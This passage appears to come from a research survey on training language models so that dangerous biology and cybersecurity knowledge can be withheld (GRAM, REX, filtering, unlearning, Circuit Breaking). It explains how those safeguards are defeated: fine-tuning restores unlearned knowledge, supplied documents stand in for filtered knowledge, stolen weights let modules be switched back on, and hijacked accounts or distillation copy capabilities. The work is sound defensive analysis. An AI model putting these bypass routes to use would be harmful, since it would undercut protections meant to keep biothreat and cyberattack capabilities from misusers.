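| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 76.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 50.3% | 27.3% |
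| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 55.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 34.0% |

Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning would strengthen or weaken the separation that GRAM creates. In REX, the separation survived instruction tuning, but the gap between the full and public versions shrank in all three biology models, and Intern-S2's public score nearly doubled. In cybersecurity, the gap stayed about the same or grew. Authorised users lost little performance, since the tuned full models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original models given the same tuning.

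This is encouraging for GRAM but not conclusive. REX adds its experts to a finished model, while GRAM's modules are trained alongside the core from the start. The tuning was also a mild test, because the researchers had removed the life-science parts of the instruction data and used no reinforcement learning. A developer who wants a good assistant for virologists would have to include virology in post-training, which could put some of that knowledge into the shared weights.

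Public users lose more accuracy, mainly in subjects close to the removed knowledge. On the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, the accuracy of the Qwen3.5 model without biosecurity knowledge fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, then recovered to 72.8% with tuning. On all other subjects, it fell from 81.7% to 79.7% over the whole procedure. The version without cybersecurity knowledge fell from 81.8% to 65.3% on computer science.

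### What the cut removes and what the cleanup hides

With its target experts cut out, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% on biology, so the remaining weights held a great deal of the knowledge. The cleanup, which changed only three layers, then lowered the score to 32.4%. Putting the target experts back into the cleaned model raised the score to 80.8%, and Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the knowledge. That conclusion overstates how much knowledge was removed with the experts, which may restore the score partly by carrying biology text past the layers damaged in the cleanup.

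Tuning seems to undo the cleanup, while the effect of the cut remains. When the researchers tuned the cut and cleaned Qwen3.5 without restoring the target experts, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score before the cleanup. Intern-S2 rose from 29.6% to 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before its cleanup. Gemma 4 recovered less, reaching 55.7% compared with 70.2% before its cleanup. Applying the cleanup to the original Qwen3.5 without any cut gave 41.6%, and tuning brought that back up to 78.8%.

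Keeping the target experts in place during tuning matters a lot, since it held the public Qwen3.5 to 42.8%. Jin and colleagues propose that the router sends text related to the dangerous subject to the target experts, which absorb the resulting updates, so removing those experts also removes the updates. The full model also handles biology well already, so tuning may do little to repair the damaged layers.

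This protection ends when the developer releases the model, because anyone who fine-tunes the public version does so without the target experts. In the closest test, Qwen3.5 went back up to 63.0% after training only on instruction data from which the researchers had removed the life sciences. Jin and colleagues say that REX's removal survives later fine-tuning, but in their experiments the fine-tuning comes before the final removal. They report no fine-tuning of the finished public model and none on dangerous text.

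### One domain at a time

REX avoids the largest expense, a new pretraining run. The second step used 273 million tokens for Qwen3.5 and biology, far fewer than pretraining a large model requires. REX gives the developer two profiles for one domain from an existing model.

The results don't show the same saving for several domains. Jin and colleagues made separate models for biology and cybersecurity, and each went through its own separation, cleanup and tuning. Together, the two Qwen3.5 models can serve a user who is allowed everything, one who is denied only biology and one who is denied only cybersecurity. Neither model can serve the anonymous user, who shouldn't have access to either domain.

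A developer could try adding two groups of target experts to one model. The router would then have to distinguish two dangerous subjects from each other as well as from general text. The cleanup also poses a problem because it changes weights that every user shares. Cleaning up cybersecurity knowledge might damage a biologist's model in ways that the biology experts can't repair.

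## What the single run saves and what still has to be paid for

REX starts from a finished model, so it doesn't need a new pretraining run, whereas GRAM needs a single new run. Anthropic says GRAM could give developers the benefits of many filtered models "at the cost of training only one model". That is nearly exact for pretraining compute, but it doesn't cover labelling, post-training or testing.

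### Five profiles, four ways

The table covers the experiment with 800 million weights and five profiles. Figures in every column except the last are multiples of the value for one ordinary baseline model. The weight counts for adapters and GRAM are calculated from the 49.2 million weights that each domain adds.

| Method | Pretraining compute | Weights stored | Weights active per token | Models to deploy |
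|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Branching with full copies | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Branching with adapters | 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.06 | 1 |
| GRAM | 1 | 1.25 | 1 to 1.06 | 1 |

Roland and colleagues limited the last three methods to the compute of one baseline run, so any overhead from these methods shows up as lower performance rather than more compute.

Five separate models also take more hardware to serve, and a model that few customers use leaves much of its hardware idle. GRAM and adapters can serve every profile from one copy of the shared weights, and their storage grows with the number of domains, not the number of profiles. Ten modules of this size would add about 62% to the model's weights and allow 1,024 profiles.

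### Two profiles or sixteen

The fivefold saving depends on the number of profiles. Filtering requires a full training run for each profile, so a developer who wants only a public model and a virology model would save half. With all 16 profiles, the saving would be sixteenfold, provided the modules work in every combination. Roland and colleagues have tested six of the 16.

These multiples compare GRAM with the alternative that uses the most compute, though. Branching to cover all 16 profiles adds only 16% to the core training compute if the branches use equal amounts of core and domain text, or 40% with the four-to-one mix used for full copies. By this calculation, GRAM would use roughly 14% to 29% less compute than branching for 16 profiles.

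Larger domains would make GRAM's advantage much bigger. If each domain were 5% the size of the core data instead of 0.25%, the 15 branches would take more than three times as much training as the base model, even with the equal mix. GRAM would still need only one run over all the text, but nobody has tested it on dual-use domains that large.

### The equal-compute rule

A GRAM model does more computation than the baseline whenever a module is on, so Roland and colleagues shorten its training to compensate. They approximate training compute, $F$, as the number of tokens, $L$, times the number of active weights, $P$:

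$$F_{\text{base}} = L_{\text{base}}\,P_{\text{base}}$$

$$F_{\text{routed}} = L_{\text{core}}\,P_{\text{core}} + L_{\text{aux}}\,(P_{\text{core}} + P_{\text{aux}})$$

$$\lambda = \frac{F_{\text{base}}}{F_{\text{routed}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{core}}$ is the number of tokens that run through the core alone, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the number that also run through a module. Multiplying both by $\lambda$ brings the total compute back to the baseline's.

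For the 800-million-weight model, $\lambda$ follows from the paper's settings. The steps below are a calculation from those settings, not a reported result:

1. Each domain has 40 million of the 16.16 billion tokens, or about 0.25%. The auxiliary factors of 3, 3, 3 and 4 add up to 13, so auxiliary batches make up about 3.2% of the total. A module runs on all of them.
2. The other 96.8% are core batches. Core robustness is 0.2, so a module runs on a fifth of these, which is 19.4% of all batches.
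3. Altogether, a module runs on 22.6% of batches. The average number of active weights is 800 + 0.226 × 49.2 = 811.1 million, or 1.4% more than the baseline's.
4. The scaling factor is 800 / 811.1, or about 0.986. GRAM therefore trains on about 1.4% fewer tokens.

That is a reduction of about 220 million tokens, more than the four auxiliary domains contain. Most of the overhead comes from running modules on core batches. The paper's description of the rule mentions modules running only on auxiliary batches, and counting only those batches would give an overhead of 0.2%.

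Because its run is shorter and includes extra auxiliary batches, GRAM trains on about 3.6% less core text than the baseline. Its core performance of 0.959 is close to what a baseline would reach if it stopped 4% early, although the margin of error is as large as the gap. To match the baseline on general text, a developer would probably have to train GRAM for a few per cent longer.

### Costs outside the pretraining budget

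Roland and colleagues labelled text by its source dataset, which takes no extra work, but a developer with an ordinary web corpus would need classifiers for every domain. Running them should take little compute, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the compute of a training run, but building them takes expert labelling. Filtering and branching need the same labels, so labelling is extra work mainly for a developer who would otherwise train a single unfiltered model.

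Missing labels can also raise GRAM's compute, because every module runs on unlabelled text. If half of the 800-million-weight model's training batches were unlabelled, it would use about 13% more active weights than the baseline on average. The modules in the partial-labelling experiment are small enough to avoid this increase. The core has 95% of the baseline's MLP width and each of the four modules has 1.25%, so running them all together uses exactly the baseline's width.

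GRAM has several settings to tune beyond those of an ordinary model: module width, auxiliary spread, core robustness and an auxiliary factor for each domain. Developers can try values on small models, which take little compute to train. Roland and colleagues trained 144 small baselines just to choose the learning rate and batch size. If each baseline used the full amount of data for its size, together they took about as much compute as training 12 models with 800 million weights, but less than a third of the compute for one model with 5 billion.

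Settings carried over from small models may not suit a large one, as happened with the auxiliary factor at 5 billion weights. A commercial developer that made a similar mistake might have to repeat its largest training run.

**Post-training.** Roland and colleagues have not worked out how to instruction-tune a GRAM model, although REX's separation partly survived instruction tuning. If one round of post-training can serve every profile, GRAM keeps its full saving. If each profile needs its own round, the saving shrinks. For example, if post-training takes a quarter as much compute as pretraining, five filtered models would take as much compute as 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 pretraining runs, and GRAM would take as much as 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the saving would fall from fivefold to 2.8-fold. If post-training took as much compute as pretraining, the saving would be only 1.7-fold. Separate post-training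 could also leave each profile with different core weights, and the developer would then have to store and deploy five models.

**Safety testing.** Sixteen profiles behave like sixteen different models, so a developer would want to check each one for whether the removed knowledge is really missing, whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and whether two permitted domains together enable something that neither does alone. A single training run doesn't make any of these tests cheaper, and trials with human participants are slow. The practical limit on the number of profiles may therefore be how many a developer can test.

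Roland and colleagues expect that building a production version of GRAM would take significant effort and add complexity that large developers may prefer to avoid.

All four methods also require the developer to choose the sensitive subjects before pretraining. If a subject turns out to be dangerous a year later, the core has already learned it, and removing it the same way requires a new pretraining run.

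### Matching profiles to verified users

GRAM determines which capabilities a model can have, but the developer still has to decide who gets which profile. Wybitul proposes starting with no verification for everyday questions and general programming, and institutional verification for advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity. In institutional verification, a third party checks the user's work email address and an authorised representative confirms the affiliation. A vaccine researcher who passed could use the profile with the virology module on.

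In Wybitul's own technical design, which he has not tested, each module has a learned gate that opens when a question calls for its knowledge. Opening the gate triggers a check of the user's credentials. If the user isn't cleared, the system stops the answer and explains which verification is required. GRAM has no such gate, so an uncleared user gets a possibly poor answer from the core alone and isn't told that a better-informed version exists. A developer could add a classifier to provide that notice.

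Even so, controlling access with GRAM would be more precise than current practice. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a question, the user gets a model that is weaker at everything, not only at the restricted subject. *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you* (Toohey, 2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. The August update still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). With GRAM, a vetted virologist could have the virology module without the cybersecurity one, and everyone else would keep nearly the full general model.

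Verification has weaknesses, among which Wybitul mentions privacy, unequal access and the friction that false alarms cause. An independent researcher without a recognised institution might be unable to qualify. Attackers can also take over verified accounts. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Separate profiles would limit the damage, since someone who took over the vaccine laboratory's account would gain access to virology capabilities but not cybersecurity ones.

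The same applies to distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes large campaigns that often use networks of fraudulent accounts. If those accounts can access only the core, their operators can't copy the knowledge in the modules. Someone using an account with the virology module turned on could still copy that module's knowledge without stealing the weights.

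### Switched off on the server

A hosted GRAM model protects against users who can only send it requests. No jailbreak can make the model use a module that the server doesn't run. But if one deployment serves every profile, the modules' weights stay on the server, and an intruder who copies all the files gets the complete model. The intruder can then turn a module back on by changing one number in the program, without fine-tuning, so such a deployment offers about as little protection against theft as an ordinary unfiltered model.

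With filtering, the developer can put only the public model on the public servers and keep the specialists' models on a smaller, better-protected system. The developer can do the same with GRAM by deleting the modules from the public servers and running a second deployment for vetted users. This gives up part of the saving on deployment but none of the saving on pretraining. The developer has the same option with adapters.

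The modules are also easy to steal because they are small. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the virology module in the 800-million-weight model takes up about 98 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for the baseline. If the developer had already published the core, anyone who obtained the module could restore the virology version.

### Deleted before release

A developer can delete the restricted modules before an open-weight release, so that the public gets only the core, and still host the complete model for vetted users. Because the developer can't withdraw published weights or monitor how people use them, the core needs thorough testing before release, including attempts to restore the missing knowledge.

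This use has attracted the most attention since the paper came out. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic listed the modular training research among potentially promising methods for making such models safer, and said that testing should settle whether they work. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* describes a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Judd Rosenblatt, a co-author of the paper, proposed that the United States build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous capabilities before release. The experiments are weak support for that plan, since the largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights and no post-training.

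When the paper came out, Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models and said it wasn't sure it ever would. Neither its July statement nor AE Studio's newsletter announces a change.

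## Whether fine-tuning brings the removed knowledge back

A developer can delete GRAM's virology module and publish the core, but can't stop anyone from training it further. The protection therefore depends on how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. Researchers measure this by fine-tuning a filtered or ablated model on text about the removed subject, then testing it on different text about that subject.

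### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A model can fail to show knowledge of virology because it never learned the subject, or because later training suppressed what it had learned. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on papers about influenza and tests it on papers about herpes viruses. If the knowledge of herpes viruses is still in the weights, a little fine-tuning may undo the suppression across the whole subject, and the model will predict facts that were not in the influenza papers. If the model never learned about herpes viruses, the fine-tuning can teach it only what the two sets of papers have in common.

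Fine-tuning on some virology papers can improve a model's predictions on others by a fair amount even if the model had no hidden knowledge of viruses, because papers on different viruses share vocabulary and methods. Some of the gain comes simply from the model assigning more probability to virology terms everywhere after training only on virology papers. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was hidden in the model. A better test compares the ablated model with a filtered model that gets the same fine-tuning. If the ablated model recovers no more than the filtered one, the test has found no sign of hidden knowledge.

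Roland and colleagues fix the amount of fine-tuning text and measure how much performance returns. They call the forget score after fine-tuning "elicited forget performance", and lower is better. Shilov and colleagues instead fine-tune until the model predicts the removed subject as well as a model trained on all the data, and count the tokens this takes.

### How MaxEnt suppresses a subject

Post-hoc unlearning is the usual source of hidden knowledge. The method that Roland and colleagues compared with GRAM, MaxEnt, starts from a finished baseline and trains it to make uninformative predictions on the unwanted subject. Entropy measures how uninformative a prediction is:

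$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.59. Four equal probabilities have the maximum entropy, 1.39.

Raising the entropy on virology papers alone would damage the rest of the model, so MaxEnt also trains on the text that the model should still predict well. In simplified form, it minimises

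$$w\,\ell_{\text{retain}} - H_{\text{forget}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary loss on the retained text, $H_{\text{forget}}$ is the average entropy on the unwanted text, and $w$ sets the balance between them. Roland and colleagues ran this for 2,000 steps per profile and tuned $w$ and the learning rate separately for each. Every profile ends up with its own weights, so MaxEnt needs as many stored models as filtering does.

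This objective depends only on the model's output, so it penalises a confident prediction about a virus but not the internal features that made the prediction possible. A small change that keeps those features from affecting the output can be enough to meet the objective. Training on the retained text limits larger changes, because predicting that text relies on many of the same weights. Fine-tuning on virology then only has to reverse the small change. This is probably why unlearning fails so quickly, and it matches the "wrapper" explanation that O'Brien and colleagues quote.

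### Recovering a story topic

In the experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short sequences from each removed topic, or about 33,000 tokens per topic. The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows the rise as a fraction of the gap between the first score and the baseline's score of 1.

| Method | Forget score before | Forget score after | Share of the gap regained |
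|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 38% |
| Branching with full copies | 0.722 | 0.806 | 30% |
| Branching with adapters | 0.692 | 0.774 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 89% |

Fine-tuning raised the scores of GRAM and filtering by about 0.09 each, so the test gives no evidence that GRAM's core had kept hidden knowledge of the topics. Branching scored lower throughout, but its base model had also received less training.

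MaxEnt regained most of the gap, and it had removed the least knowledge before fine-tuning. Completely flat predictions over the 4,096 tokens in this vocabulary would give a loss of 8.3 and a compute ratio near 0, so a score of 0.84 means the unlearning fell far short of flat predictions. The removed stories resemble the core stories so closely that flattening the predictions on the removed stories would have damaged those on the core stories.

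The filtered models can't learn much from 128 sequences about a topic that has some 40,000 stories, so much of their rise may come from adapting to a single topic. The baseline might improve in the same way if fine-tuned, but the comparison uses it without fine-tuning. MaxEnt's 0.98 could therefore overstate how much knowledge came back, though its lead over filtering is too large for this to explain.

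GRAM's resistance also depends on its settings. These results used an auxiliary spread of 0.3, but at a spread of 1, GRAM's score after fine-tuning was almost as high as MaxEnt's. Raising core robustness from 0 to 1 lowered the score after fine-tuning from 0.90 to 0.83. With 4 to 20 removable topics, this score ranged from about 0.71 to 0.84.

### Half a million tokens per domain

For virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each removed domain. That is about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the domain's text in the experiment with 800 million weights. They trained for up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out text.

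The pattern at 800 million weights was the same as with the stories. MaxEnt had a low forget score at first, but fine-tuning mostly reversed this. GRAM and the adapters' base model resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models. These results are better evidence than those from the stories because the domains contain far more specialised knowledge. They also bear on whether GRAM's core, which had updated on half of the auxiliary batches, had learned the domains but needed the modules to express them. If it had, fine-tuning should have restored more in GRAM than in a filtered model.

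Roland and colleagues repeated the test on filtering, GRAM and adapters at all seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In the smallest models, the score after fine-tuning was well above the score before it. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so fine-tuning appeared to bring back less of the removed knowledge in larger models under all three methods.

Part of this trend comes from the design of the test. The fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the amount of domain text in pretraining grew with the model:

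| Model weights | Text per domain in pretraining | Fine-tuning sample as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million tokens | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million tokens | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 249 million tokens | 0.2% |

The compute ratio compares the fine-tuned model with a baseline that trained on the whole domain. The attacker has more than a fifth as much text as the baseline had at the smallest model size, but about a five-hundredth as much at the largest. The largest fine-tuned model therefore has much more catching up to do using the same material, so the ratio would tend to fall as models get larger even if large and small models were equally easy to teach.

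A fixed budget is reasonable for an attacker who can obtain only a certain number of documents, but misleading for one who can collect more text whenever a larger model comes out. Someone could separate the two effects by giving every model the same share of its domain, which would mean about 3.3 million tokens instead of 0.5 million at 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues do not report this test.

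### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues gave their attacker enough text to recover the removed knowledge fully. They took the 254-million-weight models from the Wikipedia experiment and fine-tuned all the weights on half biology and half other text. They considered recovery complete when a model's loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU, the unlearning method that REX also uses for its cleanup.

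| Method | Fine-tuning steps to match the unfiltered model | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. The model that had unlearned biology needed less than a tenth of that amount to recover the knowledge. The strictly filtered model and the SGTM model needed about two thirds, which is close to learning the subject from scratch.

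SGTM's resistance to fine-tuning could partly reflect a weaker model, since its loss on general text was higher than that of either filtered model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took filtered models from earlier in training, when their general loss matched SGTM's, and fine-tuned those too. In the later stages of fine-tuning, SGTM recovered at the same rate as the equivalent weakly filtered model. The extra 25 steps that SGTM needed are therefore poor evidence that it resists fine-tuning better than a weak filter. A weaker model is a much less plausible explanation for SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU.

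The table also shows that filtering only delays recovery. With enough biology text, every one of these models caught up with the unfiltered one.

### Ten thousand steps of biothreat text

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest test, on models with 6.9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the WMDP-Bio papers, which they had also used to build their blocklist. Two passes over these papers came to 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using adapters.

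They compared filtering with a post-training safeguard called Circuit Breaking. It trains adapters to make the model's internal activity on dangerous text unrelated to what it was before, while leaving its activity on harmless text unchanged. A second version also disturbs the model's internal activity during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge, so that the safeguard learns to suppress it under attack.

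Before any fine-tuning, the two approaches performed about equally well, with Circuit Breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better on the cloze questions. Under attack, the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with post-training safeguards, though they may still have learned something from it. Roland and colleagues cite the study to support their warning that even filtered models should partly recover the removed knowledge when an attacker has much more data or compute.

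WMDP-Bio measures partial recovery imprecisely. Complete recovery would raise the weakly filtered model's multiple-choice score by only nine points, and a model can gain some of those points by getting better at multiple-choice questions without recovering the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspected this in a related test, where they disturbed the model's internal activity, without changing its weights, to push it towards correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions.

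**Harmless fine-tuning.** The clearest evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge comes from fine-tuning on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the same way on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change, while Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. The articles could hardly have taught the models about biothreats, so the knowledge that returned in the Circuit Breaking models must already have been in their weights. Businesses often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and could accidentally remove a post-training safeguard this way.

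Adding Circuit Breaking to filtering gave at most a slight improvement against fine-tuning, although it helped more against attacks on internal activity. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. These models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material later. But the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

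O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that even the main result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover, because a different attack might work better than theirs. Their models also had no instruction tuning.

### How the budgets compare

O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens, nearly 600 times the 0.5 million that Roland and colleagues used for each domain. But the first figure counts every paper twice, while the second counts each sequence once, even though a model could train on it up to 200 times. The ratio is about 290 for distinct text and could be as low as 3 for tokens processed, since 200 passes over Roland and colleagues' sample come to 105 million tokens.

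Comparing the amount of distinct text is probably more useful, because repeating a document adds no facts. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' collection average about 6,200 tokens, so Roland and colleagues' attacker had as much distinct text as about 84 such papers. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary. Their results support the claim that GRAM resists someone with a small collection of documents, but don't show what would happen with thousands. The closest evidence on that question is the SGTM test, which used far more text but a much smaller model and a different form of gradient routing.

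The size of the model matters as well. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used the most text, but that text amounted to only 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens in their models' pretraining. The 92 million biology tokens in Shilov and colleagues' test amounted to about 2.5% of pretraining. The larger share may be one reason the Wikipedia models recovered completely, though the two studies also measured recovery differently.

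### Someone who already has the withheld text

An attacker who has the model's weights and all the withheld text can restore the removed knowledge the same way a developer does when branching the model for vetted users, and with similarly little training. Roland and colleagues added a virology adapter to a filtered base model, which brought it close to the baseline on virology with extra training only about 0.5% as long as the original run.

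Filtering therefore protects an open-weight model mainly to the extent that suitable fine-tuning text is hard to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues similarly expect data to be the bottleneck for attackers. They point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, and each of their own attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. Because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, they infer that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert effort.

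That estimate could be too high or too low. The $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which may be much harder to find or recognise. O'Brien and colleagues note that nobody has established how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effect on a model.

The barrier also varies by subject. Roland and colleagues took their virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity papers from public repositories, so anyone could assemble a similar collection. A filter that withholds published papers mostly delays a capable attacker. Filtering would do more to protect knowledge that is scattered across many sources, requires an expert to identify, or comes from a private codebase. Researchers also routinely publish protein sequences, which could be a problem for the filtered protein models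 that the AI Security Institute judged not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro after its release

Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a good subject for a recovery test at a much larger scale. Moonshot AI said it would publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and it had already compared the released model with a version trained with the security data. An experimenter could therefore measure how much fine-tuning the released model needs to match that version.

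The first government results since the release cover the abilities the model still has. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest range. The comparison doesn't measure how much Kimi's performance could improve with further fine-tuning. But it suggests that an attacker may have little need to recover the removed knowledge, because the released model is already so capable.

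A realistic recovery test would also need more than text. Moonshot removed security data from its reinforcement-learning environments as well as its training corpus, ChinaTechNews.com reported in October 2026. An attacker trying to reproduce the missing training would therefore probably have to build practice tasks and a way to score them. O'Brien and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all tested recovery by training on documents, which is closer to relearning facts than to relearning a skill through practice.

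## Whether search, supplied documents and reasoning replace the missing knowledge

Fine-tuning puts the missing knowledge back into a filtered model's weights, but a user may be able to get answers that depend on that knowledge without changing the weights. They could paste a virology paper into the prompt and ask about it, or give the model a search tool to find the paper. A capable model might also work out the answer from the biology and chemistry it did learn. A model that resists fine-tuning well can therefore still be vulnerable to these other methods.

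### An exam with the answer attached

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered and unfiltered models with and without a supplied document. They took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP-Bio papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about biological threats from each one. Each question had to make sense on its own, have one answer that experts would know without the abstract, and be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen it. The closed-book version gives the model only the question, while the open-book version adds the abstract, which contains the answer.

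The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions. With the abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small gap exists because the best answers draw on both the prompt and the weights. They compare scores across test versions but not across kinds of question, so the results don't show whether an abstract helps more with, say, facts about a virus than with laboratory methods.

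It is also unclear how much understanding the open-book questions required. The paper describes them as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but Claude was instructed to write PhD-level questions that would take deep understanding and solid background knowledge even with the source paper at hand. The test mostly measured reading comprehension if the questions were as easy as described, but if Claude succeeded in writing harder ones, the filtered models did more than find the right sentence.

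The test was easier than a real project because the models always received the right passage, with nothing misleading beside it. An attacker has to find the relevant documents, recognise them and combine them. But the models were small and had no instruction tuning, and a stronger model would probably make better use of the same passage.

Prompts that didn't contain the missing facts helped much less. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding 16 other questions with their answers to the prompt, and separately a string of text optimised to produce correct answers. Both methods mostly failed on the filtered models, especially on cloze questions. Exam practice also made little difference. After training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which the researchers had removed biological-research material, the weakly filtered model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered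 model's score rose by about the same amount. So the filtered models mainly lacked information, which the abstracts supplied.

A stricter filter might leave a model less able to use a supplied document. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models repeated medical words from a question but almost always misused them. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria. A model that understands medical vocabulary this poorly may not learn much from a medical paper. But these models had at most 1.8 billion weights, and a larger model might learn the vocabulary from the paper itself.

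### Circuit-Breaking

Filtering leaves a model able to read about dangerous subjects. Circuit-Breaking, the post-training safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, interferes with the reading itself. At each layer, a model represents the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Circuit-Breaking trains small adapters at several layers (six in these experiments) to keep the vectors for harmless text as they were and to turn the vectors for dangerous text at right angles to their original direction. The cosine measures how far two vectors point the same way:

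$$\cos(h,h_0)=\frac{h\cdot h_0}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h_0\rVert}$$

Here $h_0$ is the original vector and $h$ is the new one. If $h_0$ is (3, 4), then (6, 8) has a cosine of 1 because it points in the same direction, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. Later layers that rely on the old direction can no longer get the information from it. This happens whether the text requires knowledge stored in the weights or comes from a document in the prompt.

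O'Brien and colleagues found that Circuit-Breaking complemented filtering. Filtered models with Circuit-Breaking resisted answering the biology questions correctly even when the abstract gave the answer. They also resisted the 16-example prompts better than models with filtering alone, with similar scores on general tests. But a little fine-tuning, even on harmless text, removes Circuit-Breaking, and no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning combined with retrieval.

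The extra protection is therefore most reliable on a hosted service, where users can't freely fine-tune the model. The host can also inspect the documents that users supply. The developer of an open-weight model can't inspect them, and so has more need of a safeguard like Circuit-Breaking, but can't rely on it to survive fine-tuning.

### Models that do their own research

With a search tool, the user no longer has to find the documents. This was part of Jerry Wei's case against filtering at Anthropic, as he expected gaps in a model's learned knowledge to matter less as models do more of their own research. He said Anthropic had also tried to filter "this kind of data" but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. He didn't explain which data he meant or give any measurements.

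A reply to Wei's post develops this into an argument that filtering is redundant. Suppose a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, and no amount of fine-tuning could restore it. The model could still find the knowledge on the web. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to use its tools this way, or monitor what it reads and writes. But a developer who could do either reliably could protect an unfiltered model in the same way, and wouldn't need the filter.

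The argument depends on the word "reliably". Yu and colleagues (2025), cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that language models often fail to behave safely once they have retrieval tools. Filtering can still make imperfect monitoring more effective. An attacker who uses an unfiltered model has to get a question and its answer past the monitor. With a filtered model, the attacker also has to get the source material past it, and a virology paper is hard to disguise so that the model can still understand it. The attacker could split the material into harmless-looking pieces, but that takes more work and more knowledge of the subject.

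An answer posted with Roland and colleagues' blog post on GRAM similarly argues that if someone feeds a hosted model large amounts of virology text, the developer can monitor and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody monitors their prompts. The redundancy argument doesn't apply to them either, since it assumes safeguards that users can't remove.

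The same answer argues that a model that has to look everything up is at least less efficient than one that already knows the subject, since it might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. That is true, but the compute involved is a weak deterrent. A million tokens is about 160 papers of the average length in the WMDP-Bio collection. By the usual estimate, a model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, a million tokens would take

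$$2 \times 6.9\times10^{9} \times 10^{6} \approx 1.4\times10^{16}$$

operations. At the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in training, one of their processors would need about 25 seconds. A model with a hundred times as many active weights would need about 40 minutes. (Very long prompts add some computation that this estimate leaves out.)

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, three times as many as reading. If the model is open-weight, an attacker who expects to reread the same papers many times could therefore save compute by fine-tuning on them. Choosing the right papers and noticing when the model has misunderstood them is a greater obstacle than compute, though an agent that searches well does part of this work.

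### How O'Brien's view changed

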